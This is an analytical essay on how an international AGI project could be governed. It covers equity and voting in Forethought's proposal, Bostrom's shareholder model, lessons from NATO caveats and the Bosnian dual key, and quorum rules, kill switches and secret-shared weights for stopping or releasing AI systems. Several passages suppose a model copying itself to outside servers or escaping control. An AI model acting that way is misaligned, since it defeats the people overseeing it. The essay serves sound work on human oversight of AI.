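The United States could have this power from the first day. The 23 percent would be sold in stages, and unsold equity would carry no votes. If the treaty counted only voting equity, the American share would therefore begin at 67.5 percent or more. Other governments could dilute that share by buying in later, but excluding a willing applicant and amending the treaty are both major decisions, so the United States could keep those governments out or change the rules before they joined.

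If all equity counted, the same distribution that could give the United States sole control could instead give each of its eight partners a veto. If companies held 23 percent and the reserved equity did not vote, the founders together would have 67 percent, barely more than two thirds. If the eight smaller founders held equal amounts, any one of them could then block every major decision.

Existing treaties address this by defining whose votes count. When Intelsat became a private company, its member states kept an intergovernmental body, ITSO, to oversee the company's public obligations. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) explains that its assembly needs two thirds of the states "present and voting" on matters of substance, so absent states cannot block a decision. Forethought's draft would need a similar definition for equity. It would also need to restore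 the founders' test, which would require the United States to win over at least five other founders, whichever total the treaty used.

Intelsat's 1971 agreement is a precedent for counting both money and states. It could take effect only when two thirds of the states in the interim agreement had accepted it, and those states also had to represent two thirds of the investment quotas.

### The argument over an American majority

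Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks a project on other terms would not be feasible. The United States leads in AI, and without a joint project it would probably dominate the field through its companies or a national programme. Other governments would then have no formal votes, so a minority stake with some control over the most important decisions would be an improvement for them.

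The United States would gain partners to share the cost, easier access to foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Its allies could also apply pressure by withholding chipmaking equipment, closing their markets to American AI or forbidding their citizens to work on it. Forethought acknowledges that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they might lose all influence over it. It argues that the threats would not need to be very credible because the project would ask the United States to give up so little.

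But if the United States gives up so little, its partners also gain little from joining. The eight founders would pay about $167 billion towards a trillion-dollar run and have no voting power on ordinary questions, though they would share in the profits. Whether joining was worthwhile would depend mainly on their power over major decisions, and the draft treaty might give them none there either.

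Intelsat partly supports the claim that a dominant country will share control. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built the system alone, yet it accepted rules that sometimes required allied votes. It did so because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union that would impress poorer countries, and because it needed ground stations abroad. The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs their chipmaking equipment. Those allies might therefore be able to obtain more than 15 percent, although harder bargaining would probably take longer.

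The main objection is that most of humanity would have little say over a technology that could affect everyone. The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population but would hold two thirds of the equity. India, with almost a fifth of the population, would receive about 0.9 percent of the equity from the reserve if every country qualified, and it might have no vote. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes the proposal's footnotes, concedes that the plan underrepresents most people. It argues that the plan may still be the best available if the project needs the United States and the United States would not accept less influence.

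Even if this is right, it justifies an American majority only as a condition of American participation. It does not give excluded countries a reason to regard the project's decisions as legitimate. Ryan's objection to a coalition of democracies also applies here, because states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Forethought proposes offering non-members profits, access to models and promises to respect their sovereignty. These might persuade non-members to cooperate, but would not give them control.

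The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreements. Members would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This could repeat the bargain of 1964, in which the other countries accepted American control at first and expected more influence later.

The earlier bargain worked partly because everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink. AGI might widen America's lead. If it did, the United States would have less reason to give up its majority, and other members would have less power to insist. Many of the most important decisions would also have been made by then. The proposal would give founding members kill switches for the data centres and separate pieces of the encrypted model weights, in case the United States broke its promises.

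In the proposal's footnotes, the author also expresses more doubt about whether such a project is desirable. The author now thinks it more likely that any sudden acceleration in AI progress will be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI systems behave as intended. Both would weaken the case for putting all frontier development under one organisation.

### Buying votes in a company

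Governments could also obtain votes without a treaty, by buying shares. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, with shares open to investors around the world. Individuals, pension funds and governments, including rivals of the company's home country, could all own part of it. Private shareholders could vote too, whereas Forethought would give companies and individuals no vote.

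Votes need not match ownership in this model either. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote, a second class carries 10 and a third carries 1,000. Anyone might be able to buy ordinary shares, while the other two classes could be open only to citizens of countries that agreed to a framework for responsible AI. The company could also allocate 1,000-vote shares to important parties when it is founded.

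Differences in votes per share can separate profit from control almost completely. Suppose the company issues a million ordinary shares with one vote each and a thousand shares with 1,000 votes each. Holders of the thousand shares would receive about 0.1 percent of the profits but have half the votes. Bostrom suggests that the company might cap the stake of any single foreign country and its citizens at some high share, such as 20 percent. The cap would have to apply to votes as well as shares, or a country could stay well below it and still control the company.

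Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an AGI project owned by the United States alone, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates the coefficient at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. For a US project, it would be about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

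This comparison is with a project owned by one country, not a joint project like Forethought's. It also assumes that the company's owners would resemble the world's shareholders, although its founders and early investors might keep large stakes. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. Shares with extra votes could make control much more unequal than ownership.

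The model's main advantage is that it could be set up quickly. Much of it already exists, since investors around the world can buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and many chip suppliers. It also relies on property law that companies and courts already understand, and it needs less public money than an Intelsat for AGI. Political and business leaders who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose the seizure of those shares.

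Bostrom concedes that some countries might still prefer an intergovernmental project, which they might consider a more legitimate way to introduce such an important technology than a foreign company. The company's taxes would also go mainly to the country where it was based. The United States could offer foreign investors lower taxes, but he thinks other governments would be more likely to get favourable treatment from a joint project.

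For safety decisions, the host government's legal powers could matter more than any shareholder's votes. An American company would decide whether to release a model, but the US government could forbid the release or halt development until the company met certain standards. This would divide command between the company and its host government. A foreign government with 20 percent of the votes would need enough other shareholders to join it to block a release that the US government allowed. It could ban the model in its own market, but that would offer little protection against dangers from the model's use abroad.

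## What divided command did in Afghanistan and Bosnia

A government that loses a vote in a coalition can still keep its own people out of whatever the majority decided. Armies have long experience of this, because governments that lend soldiers to a joint commander keep authority over them. A lent unit therefore has two chains of command, one from the joint headquarters and one from its own government, and the government can overrule the headquarters.

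In the spring of 2006 rioters attacked a small Norwegian team in Meymana, a city in north-western Afghanistan, after a misunderstanding about what an aid organisation was doing. *NATO at War*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, describes what followed. The Norwegians had too little firepower and called for help. They belonged to the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which had other troops nearby, most importantly the Germans, but those troops' governments had forbidden them to leave their assigned areas. British troops, who were moving into Helmand province in the south, eventually sent a relief force. A senior American general called the episode "a near thing".

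Soldiers call a restriction like the German one a *caveat*, meaning a limit a government places on what its own forces or staff may do under joint command. At a summit in Riga that November, the governments concerned agreed that their troops could go anywhere in Afghanistan in an emergency. A 2009 paper by Auerswald and Saideman, also called *NATO at War*, points out that it remained unclear what counted as an emergency. Commanders therefore still could not include these troops in their plans.

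### How governments keep control of the troops they lend

A caveat deals with situations that a government can foresee. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) cites NATO generals who knew of between 50 and 80 caveats in Afghanistan. Some forbade troops to fire unless fired upon. Others kept troops from operating at night or in snow, and one country would not let its soldiers join missions alongside a historical rival.

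Caveats can restrict information as well as movement. Germany's mandate for Afghanistan excluded Operation Enduring Freedom, a separate American-led mission against terrorists. German staff therefore could not pass on photographs from their reconnaissance planes if that mission might use them. The United States and Britain, the two largest contributors to ISAF, took part in both missions, so a photograph might reach only some of Germany's allies, or none.

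Governments normally tell the joint headquarters about their official caveats, and NATO planners have kept lists of them since the Bosnian operations of the 1990s. Commanders may learn of unofficial caveats only when a unit declines an order. Officers also described "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves to avoid a political row at home. Researchers, like commanders, have trouble finding out what the limits are. A Canadian member of parliament who had stayed at a German base said that German troops did not operate at night, but German politicians and officers denied it.

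For unforeseen orders, each contingent has an officer who holds its "red card", the right to refuse on behalf of the home government. The officer may call the capital first, which takes time and can start an argument there.

A government can also withhold equipment. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO commanders thought American Apache helicopters would be the best weapon against Serb ground forces. President Clinton's administration sent them to Albania, required the crews to train at length and never authorised them to fight. The United States, the alliance's largest member, thus limited its contribution much as smaller members did.

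### Which governments set the tightest limits

Caveats shifted the burden-sharing argument among NATO members from how much each country spent to how many soldiers each lost. By the end of 2009, Germany had one and a half times as many troops in Afghanistan as Canada but had lost about a fifth as many soldiers.

| Country | Troops in ISAF, late 2009 | Killed in action, 2001–9 | Killed per million inhabitants |
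|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 750 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Canada | 2,830 | 138 | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | 9,000 | 245 | 4.0 |
| United States | 31,855 | 947 | 3.1 |
| France | 3,070 | 36 | 0.6 |
| Germany | 4,245 | 29 | 0.4 |

The figures come from *NATO at War*, which warns that NATO's troop numbers are inexact. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of caveats, since they depend on where the fighting was. But where a country chose to serve was often itself a caveat, because the south and east were much more dangerous than the north.

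Saideman and Auerswald attribute the differences to how each country is governed. In a coalition cabinet, several parties have to agree before troops can deploy, and the least willing party can demand conditions, which become caveats. A president, or a prime minister whose party has a majority, has less need to bargain, so the limits depend more on what that leader learned from earlier missions.

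The evidence comes from about 85 interviews with officials and officers, including more than 30 Canadians, 15 Germans and 10 French. In 2009 Germany, which had a coalition government and a powerful parliament, imposed notoriously tight limits on its troops. Canada gave its commanders wide freedom, and France, with a strong president, fell in between and had recently become more flexible. Public opinion explains this pattern poorly. Canada loosened its limits while the mission was losing support at home, and France moved troops into more dangerous areas although the French public disliked the war.

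Canada, however, doesn't fit the theory easily. It had minority governments for most of the period, and according to the theory these should bargain and impose conditions as coalitions do. Saideman and Auerswald reply that Canadian politics still left the main decisions to individual leaders. This may be true, but a theory is hard to test if researchers can reclassify a country after seeing how it behaved. Denmark is also a difficult case, because it had a coalition government but lost more soldiers per head than any other contributor. The theory describes a tendency, and three countries are too few to show how strong it is.

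NATO was the most practised alliance in the world and still could not get rid of caveats, but its institutions made them easier to work around. Planners had lists of the official caveats, and senior officers who had served together in the Balkans usually knew what one another's units could not do. Governments could also regularly press one another for changes at summits, as they did at Riga.

The coalition the United States assembled for Iraq in 2003 had less of this, and the Americans were surprised by how little some of their partners could do. Japanese troops had to rely on the Dutch to guard their camp, and a Thai battalion could not leave its own camp. The comparison is loose, because the two coalitions had different members and fought different wars, but it suggests that a permanent organisation can make refusals more predictable even if it cannot prevent them.

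### Two keys for air power over Bosnia

In Bosnia, the United Nations and NATO could each stop the other from acting, whereas a reluctant government in Afghanistan could withhold only its own troops. During the war of 1992 to 1995, the UN had peacekeepers on the ground and NATO had aircraft overhead. In August 1993 NATO offered to bomb the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, but some of its members wanted to choose the times and places of the strikes themselves. The UN Secretary-General objected that the UN was responsible for the safety of its people there.

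The compromise of 9 August 1993 became known as the *dual key*, a rule that two authorities must separately consent to an action. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, any air strike needed the agreement of both the UN force commander and the NATO commander for southern Europe, each of whom needed authority from his own organisation. Officials distinguished air strikes, which could hit distant targets for a wider purpose, from close air support, which protected peacekeepers under immediate attack.

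The arrangement could support a credible threat. Within a week the Serbs had agreed to pull back from two mountains above Sarajevo, which the UN command in Bosnia attributed partly to the threat of bombing. In February 1994, after a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, NATO gave both sides ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons or place them under UN control. Most of the guns around the city stopped firing for several months.

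But NATO and the UN wanted different things from air power. NATO hoped to force the Serbs to lift the siege, while UN officials worried about reprisals against lightly armed peacekeepers. In November 1994 NATO wanted to put the Serb airfield at Udbina out of use, but the UN agreed only to an attack on the runway, not the aircraft. The governments that supplied the peacekeepers also disagreed among themselves. When 17 of their ambassadors spoke at a meeting that month, nine supported the UN's restraint and eight could not understand it.

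Troops in the UN force in Bosnia also answered to their own governments. In September 1993 the force commander ordered part of a Nordic battalion to Srebrenica, a mainly Muslim town surrounded by Serb forces. The battalion's commander refused on instructions from the Swedish government. The Canadians already there had to stay until a Dutch battalion replaced them in January 1994.

### Requests for air support at Srebrenica

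The Security Council had declared Srebrenica a "safe area", but in July 1995 about 2,000 Serb soldiers attacked it with tanks and artillery. The Dutch UN battalion there had some 150 fighting men. After the town fell on 11 July, Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

The fullest account of the requests for air support is the UN inquiry *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999). Kofi Annan wrote it as Secretary-General, but he had been head of peacekeeping in 1995, so he was judging decisions he had taken part in. A request from the Dutch battalion had to pass through a regional headquarters in Tuzla and the Bosnia command in Sarajevo before it reached the force commander in Zagreb. Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative, also based in Zagreb, had to approve close air support unless he delegated that power.

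| Date in July 1995 | Request for close air support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | From the Dutch battalion | Sarajevo turns it down |
| 8 | From the Dutch commander, after tank fire hits one of his posts | Sarajevo discourages it and prefers to withdraw the soldiers |
| 9 | In writing from Sarajevo to Zagreb | Zagreb keeps it as a standing request |
| 10, morning | Possibly from the Dutch battalion, but no written record exists | Unknown |
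| 10, evening | From the Dutch battalion, with approval from Tuzla and Sarajevo | The force commander postpones action until morning |
| 11, morning | One or two from the Dutch battalion | Zagreb approves close air support at 12:17 |

The inquiry concluded that officers at various levels had turned down at least three requests, and possibly five, before the town fell. Staff in Sarajevo stopped the early ones, and their superiors in Zagreb appear to have agreed with their decision on 8 July. Yet on 9 July an aide in Zagreb told Akashi that no request had arrived, which was technically true because the Sarajevo staff had not passed any on. The Sarajevo staff had believed the Serbs wanted only the southern part of the enclave. Serb documents suggest this was correct at first, and that the attackers decided to take all of it after meeting so little resistance.

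Poor information was a problem the next day too. Early on 10 July an explosion drove a Dutch armoured vehicle off the road, and an officer blamed a grenade thrown by the Muslim defenders. He had corrected this by 13:00, because a Serb tank had fired on the vehicle sent to recover the first one, but the Security Council still heard the original version.

That evening the Serb infantry advanced again, and the Dutch fired flares and shot over their heads. The force commander asked NATO to have its pilots ready in their cockpits, but then decided to wait. It was dark, the soldiers were hard to identify from the air, and the Serbs said they had stopped. The Dutch commander in Srebrenica, Thom Karremans, also thought aircraft would not be useful then and wanted them available at 06:00.

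On the morning of 11 July the Dutch soldiers sat in their bunkers expecting large-scale air strikes, while their superiors waited to hear that the Serbs had resumed the attack. The battalion seems to have sent a new request at 07:45, but the battalion may have used the wrong form, or the fax line to Tuzla may have been down. The request reached Zagreb at about 11:00, just as the Serb attack resumed. By then NATO's planes, in the air since 06:00, had gone back to Italy to refuel.

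Akashi approved close air support at 12:17, and two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40. This was nearly seven hours after the battalion's request, and a Serb flag had been flying in the town for half an hour. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and to shell the refugees if the bombing continued. Akashi recalled that the Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, telephoned to ask him to stop the bombing because the Serbs were too close to Dutch troops, and Akashi complied.

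These requests failed or slowed inside the UN's own chain, which had several offices where a request could stop. NATO did not turn any of them down. If four offices in a row each forwarded 80 percent of the valid requests they received, only 41 percent would get through. The last intervention came from a national government that held neither key.

### Why the August air campaign went ahead

Ministers met in London on 21 July and warned that any attack on Goražde, another safe area, would bring a "substantial and decisive response". Russia objected that the announced conclusions did not fully reflect its views. On 25 July NATO's council authorised air strikes to defend Goražde, and a week later it extended the authorisation to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihać. Akashi complained that the new rules made strikes almost automatic. The Secretary-General overruled him and gave the force commander the UN's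 power to approve strikes, so military commanders now made the decision for both the UN and NATO.

On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people in and around the same Sarajevo market. The force commander was away on personal business, and his key had passed to General Rupert Smith, the British commander of UN troops in Bosnia. Smith's experts concluded that the Serbs had fired the round. He kept this finding from the Serbs and the press to protect some of his soldiers, who were still leaving Goražde through Serb-held territory. At about 20:00 he turned his key without consulting his UN superiors or the governments that had supplied the troops. UN headquarters in New York found out six hours later.

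The bombing began at 03:00 on 30 August, about 40 hours after the mortar attack. At Srebrenica, bombs had fallen within seven hours of the battalion's last request. The slower August response worked better partly because Smith could choose when to act and use the delay to get his people out of danger, whereas at Srebrenica the attackers were advancing by the hour.

The generals also changed the rule for ending the strikes, which were now to continue until both commanders judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended. On paper, neither commander could stop the campaign alone once it had begun, although either could have prevented it from starting.

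### How much the dual key explains

In June 2015 former ministers, diplomats and officers met in The Hague to discuss Srebrenica. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), they agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. They also blamed an unclear mandate, a lack of political will and poor intelligence. Many of them had taken part in the decisions, and may have found it easier to agree that the procedure was bad than to agree on whose judgement had been wrong.

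The dual key was in place when the threat of bombing worked in 1993 and 1994, when air power arrived too late in July 1995, and when the campaign went ahead that August, so it cannot by itself explain such different results. Several other things changed between July and August.

| | Srebrenica, 6 to 11 July | Sarajevo, 28 to 30 August |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the UN key | Akashi for close air support, the Secretary-General for air strikes | Smith, in the force commander's absence |
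| Holder of the NATO key | Commander for southern Europe | The same |
| Public position of governments | Divided over the use of force | Commitment to respond to attacks, with Russian objections |
| UN troops in danger of capture | 30 Dutch soldiers in Serb-held territory by 9 July | Last exposed unit out of Serb-held territory before Smith acted |
| UN guns near the fighting | Rapid reaction force not yet operational | 600-round barrage from the same force |
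| Knowledge of who had fired | Wrong report to the Security Council | Finding against the Serbs on the same day |

The risk of hostage-taking probably weighed heavily on UN officials. Smith had described how the Serbs seized UN staff to prevent air strikes, according to documents that the National Security Archive released for the Hague conference. The Serbs had taken many peacekeepers captive in May and June 1995, and on 8 July the force commander described the troops in the safe areas as 900 potential hostages. Annan later listed the fear of reprisals among the UN's four reasons for avoiding air power. Two others were that bombing would make the UN a party to the war and that it would disrupt food deliveries. The fourth, and the only one that directly concerned the dual key, was that nobody knew whether the UN could turn its key back once the strikes had started.

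NATO might not have acted even if it had not needed the UN's approval. Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister in 1995, told the conference that the United States, France and Britain had secretly agreed to a pause in bombing that June without informing him. If Kok was right, NATO's leading members were as reluctant as the UN. Records of the three leaders' telephone calls were still classified in 2015. Annan's inquiry had investigated a different allegation, that a UN commander had promised the Serbs not to use air power in return for the hostages' release, and found nothing to support it.

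The level at which the UN held its key mattered too. Florence Hartmann, a researcher quoted in the FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, says that from late May to late July only the UN's political leaders could authorise air strikes, while its generals could recommend them. This fits the UN's account of 11 July, in which the Secretary-General offered Akashi the power to order air strikes that morning and Akashi declined.

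Chance also played a part in August, because the force commander, who had urged caution less than two weeks before the mortar attack, was absent. He might have turned the key as Smith did, or consulted New York and lost a day or more. The result may have depended on who held the power to decide, as with the presidents and prime ministers in Saideman and Auerswald's study.

The dual key probably mattered because it let UN officials who feared for their troops prevent strikes without having to persuade NATO, and because it added delay once they had agreed. But their reluctance had causes other than the dual key, and many of the governments behind both organisations shared it.

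This makes it hard to judge the effect of joint command by counting victories. Even if coalitions under a single commander won more often than others, the command might not be the reason. Governments that agree on their aims accept a single commander more easily, and their agreement may also help them win. In Bosnia, the UN gave its key to the generals only after the London meeting, by which time more governments were willing to use air strikes.

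A simple count will also make unified command look less useful than it is if coalitions unite their command when they are losing. In 1918, for example, the Allies of the First World War gave the French general Ferdinand Foch authority to coordinate their armies after a German offensive had nearly separated them. A fair test would compare coalitions that agreed equally well and were in similar difficulty, but few wars are alike in both respects.

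### The case for letting members refuse

In June 1999, as the Kosovo war ended, a Russian unit occupied the airport at Pristina before NATO's troops could reach it. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered British soldiers to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements. James Blunt, who led the foremost British unit, questioned the order. Blunt's superior, General Mike Jackson, refused to carry it out and told Clark that he was not going to start the Third World War for him. Clark appealed to the head of Britain's armed forces, without success.

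Nobody knows whether the Russians would have fought. But a clash between nuclear powers could have been catastrophic, while refusing meant that Russia kept an airport for longer than NATO wanted. The red card is most useful in cases like this, where mistakenly acting would do far more harm than mistakenly refusing. At Srebrenica, by contrast, failing to act proved far worse than the reprisals that officials feared.

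The right to refuse missions also brings in members who would otherwise stay out. NATO wrote its plan for Afghanistan broadly so that governments could opt out of missions their laws or politicians would not allow. A less willing party in a coalition cabinet may accept a limited deployment that it would otherwise have vetoed. Germany, which had 4,245 troops in ISAF, might have sent many fewer without caveats.

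Such troops are more useful for some jobs than for others. The Canadian general Rick Hillier, who had commanded ISAF, thought that a heavily restricted contingent would have no effect in southern Afghanistan and might meet disaster. Other officers said it could at least guard bases. Planners may also count on a restricted unit that turns out to be unavailable, as happened at Meymana. Saideman and Auerswald think that caveats and troop shortages eased the pressure on the insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its own force in 2009, although American strategy was also changing for other reasons.

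### What carries over to AI safety bodies

Staff whom governments lend to an AI safety body would still answer to their employers at home. If Britain and Canada exchange testers, as they have agreed to explore, each tester will still have to follow home rules on secrecy and contact with foreign companies. A British specialist might find a flaw in an American model and be free to tell only some members of the joint team. The closest military parallel is the German photographs. Washington reportedly asked companies to keep unreleased models from the British institute. It later withdrew the request, which would have had a similar effect on the whole institute.

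A coalition could ask each member to list such restrictions before a test begins, as NATO's planners did. It would also need to define the emergencies in which the restrictions lapse, which the Riga agreement failed to do. A duty officer working at night can apply a condition such as "any case in which a model has reached outside computers without permission". Rehearsals would help reveal unofficial limits, since a government may not know it objects to a task until its own staff have to do it.

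Divided command would also cause delays in an AI safety coalition. Suppose a joint team finds on a Friday evening that a model is copying itself to outside servers. The team tells its director, who tells a ministry, which wants to consult the governments whose companies are involved. At Srebrenica, people at the bottom of a similar chain thought help was coming, while those at the top thought nobody had asked for it. A single record of requests, open to every office in the chain, would have shown Akashi on 9 July that Sarajevo had already turned some down.

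Governments may also have something like hostages in an AI crisis. A country whose hospitals or tax offices depend on a model would hesitate to have it switched off, however dangerous it looked. Smith moved his soldiers before he acted, and the equivalent for AI would be to arrange a replacement system in advance.

Other parts of the military record are a poor guide to AI coalitions. Cabinets impose caveats on their soldiers mostly to keep them alive. A government that restricts its testers is more likely to be protecting secrets or companies, so the domestic bargaining that Saideman and Auerswald describe may produce different limits, or fewer. Mistakenly stopping a model would also usually do less harm than a mistaken air strike, because it kills nobody directly unless something vital depends on the model.

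In Bosnia, too, both key holders knew who the attackers were and could see their tanks, even if they misjudged what the Serbs intended. But members of an AI coalition may disagree about whether there is any danger. A developer can say that a test was badly built, and no visible damage will quickly prove it wrong. The Serb army also held neither key to NATO's aircraft, whereas under the Paris declaration the developers control the mechanisms for interrupting their own models.

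## Who may stop or release a powerful AI system

Companies sometimes pause their own models, but a coalition also needs rules for cases where the owner refuses. The *quorum rule* sets how many members must consent before the coalition acts. A deadlock blocks a release but lets a running model continue, so requiring more members to consent can make releases safer but also make a dangerous model harder to stop.

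### Counting consents

Suppose a running system has become dangerous, and each member government of a coalition has a 0.9 probability of agreeing to stop it, whatever the others do. A member might fail to agree because it misreads the evidence or because nobody can reach the right official. If every member must consent, a coalition of two will stop the system with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. For a coalition of nine, the probability falls to 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the system would be left running about six times in ten.

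If six of the nine consents are enough, the probability of getting at least six is 0.99, the sum of the probabilities of getting exactly six (0.045), seven (0.172), eight (0.387) and nine (0.387).

A low quorum for stopping a system makes it more likely that a safe one will be stopped by mistake. If any one of nine members may stop the system, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken stop is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. If the question comes up every month, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a year is about 89 percent.

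| Consents needed, out of nine | Obvious danger (each agrees 90% of the time) | Hidden danger (each agrees 30% of the time) | No danger (each errs 2% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | over 99.9% | 96% | 17% |
| Two | over 99.9% | 80% | 1.3% |
| Three | over 99.9% | 54% | under 0.1% |
| Six | 99% | 2.5% | almost never |
| Nine | 39% | almost never | almost never |

The table gives the chance that the coalition stops the system. A six-of-nine rule works very well when the danger is obvious but almost never works when few members would recognise it in time. Requiring a second consent removes most mistaken stops, but the coalition then misses one hidden danger in five instead of one in 25.

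Whether one member should be able to stop a system alone, or two should have to agree, depends on how much harm a missed stop does compared with a mistaken one. If there is a hidden danger on one occasion in a hundred, letting any one member stop the system is better only if a missed stop does roughly a hundred times as much harm as a mistaken one. That may be true of a system that could escape control, but is unlikely for one that gives poor medical advice.

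A high quorum is safer for releases. If each of nine members independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, a rule requiring six consents would let it through about six times in 100,000. The same rule would also delay safe models. A coalition could therefore require six consents to release a model and one or two to stop it. Restarting a stopped system is a kind of release, so it should also require six.

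*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a similar asymmetry for a project run by the American government alone. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would have to present evidence that moving to the next stage of development was safe before it could do so, and a board of technical experts would have the legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models.

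### When members do not judge independently

If all nine governments rely on the same test report, their votes amount to one judgement. If that report misses a real danger one time in ten and every government follows it, the stop goes ahead 90 percent of the time under every rule in the table. The six-of-nine rule then loses most of the protection against error that it has when governments judge independently, while unanimity does much better. Mistaken stops would also happen 2 percent of the time under every rule if they all came from the same report. Extra members improve the decision only if they bring separate evidence, which is a reason to have at least two institutes test the same model.

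Members may also judge by their interests. If one of the nine is home to the developer and would agree to a needed stop only 30 percent of the time, the chance of unanimous consent falls from 39 to 13 percent. Under a six-of-nine rule, the stop would still go ahead 97 percent of the time. But if four members always protect one another's companies, the other five cannot approve a stop, however clear the danger is.

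When any one member can order a stop, a government can use that power against a foreign competitor while claiming to be worried about safety. The 2 percent in the example covers only honest mistakes. A coalition could limit the damage by having one member's stop order expire after a few days unless other members confirm it.

Test results often leave room for such disputes. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions correctly and be unable to help a non-expert build a weapon. A biased government can therefore easily find a respectable reason for its vote.

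Consent that arrives too late has the same effect as a refusal. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence messages introduced in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A coalition would need a similar channel to every government whose consent it required, and the slowest government could hold up the decision.

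### Vetoes over nuclear missiles

Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963, when the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in England. Launching them required a joint decision by the two governments, so either could veto a launch. A British officer held the key that launched a missile, and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead.

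This rule suited a missile because a missile that stays on the ground does no harm. A running AI system, however, needs no further consent to continue. The Thor arrangement is therefore a good model for releasing an AI system but a poor one for stopping it. The Bosnian dual key had a similar weakness when peacekeepers under attack needed help.

The British veto also covered only the Thor missiles. The United States could have attacked with weapons based elsewhere, and Britain had nuclear bombers of its own. Similarly, a veto over one AI model does little to restrain a member that has another model of its own.

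In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, partly to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without weapons of its own. In the 1963 version, 25 ships with crews from several countries would have carried eight missiles each. The allies would have helped pay for the fleet, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing. The fleet might never have fired if several governments had to consent, but letting it fire without Washington's consent would have put nuclear weapons under new control. France stayed out, Britain was reluctant and the Soviet Union objected. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan at the end of 1964, and NATO later set up a committee in which allies could discuss nuclear planning.

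A veto helps a government that fears others will act. West Germany mainly feared that the United States would not use its weapons if the Soviet army attacked, and a veto could not make it use them. Likewise, a member of an AI coalition needs a veto if it fears a reckless release, and the power to stop a system if it fears others will leave a dangerous one running.

### A kill switch and a piece of the model

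Forethought would give the nine founders of its proposed AGI project both kinds of power, whatever their share of the votes. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The proposal does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. If one founder could, the first row of the table would apply, including the high risk of a mistaken stop.

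The switches are meant to prevent the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has created AGI. The United States might not accept them, according to a footnote in Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the proposal. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A small founder could then protest but not stop the project. If each country owned the chips on its territory, the eight founders other than the United States could together destroy only half of the computing power.

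The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to cooperate to use them. Forethought mentions a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In a simple case where two members must cooperate, the secret is a number, the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the number, but one point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. For six of nine, the line is replaced by a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. Since model weights are very large, the members would probably divide the much shorter key that decrypts them.

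The United States would need pieces from five other founders to unlock the weights. Its close intelligence partners, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could supply four, so the group would need only one more country. The model would stay locked if any four founders refused to supply their pieces or lost them.

Dividing the weights gives the founders a veto over starting the model but does not help them stop it once it is running. The data centre needs a readable copy of the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines may be able to duplicate that copy. To stop the running model, the founders would need the kill switches.

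### A draft treaty with two vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building such a system until the dangers are under control, possibly for decades.

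The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some 2025 models already exceeded. Who must consent would depend on the decision. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously on any new policy. A technical body under the council, led by a director-general, would monitor compliance.

| Decision | Whose consent it needs | If the United States and China disagree |
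|---|---|---|
| Start a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run does not start |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | The technical body, but either government can veto its decisions | The run can continue |
| Tighten a limit in an emergency | The director-general for 30 days, then both governments | The old limit returns |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both governments | No inspection takes place |
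| Use force against a prohibited project | Any single member of the treaty | The member can still act |

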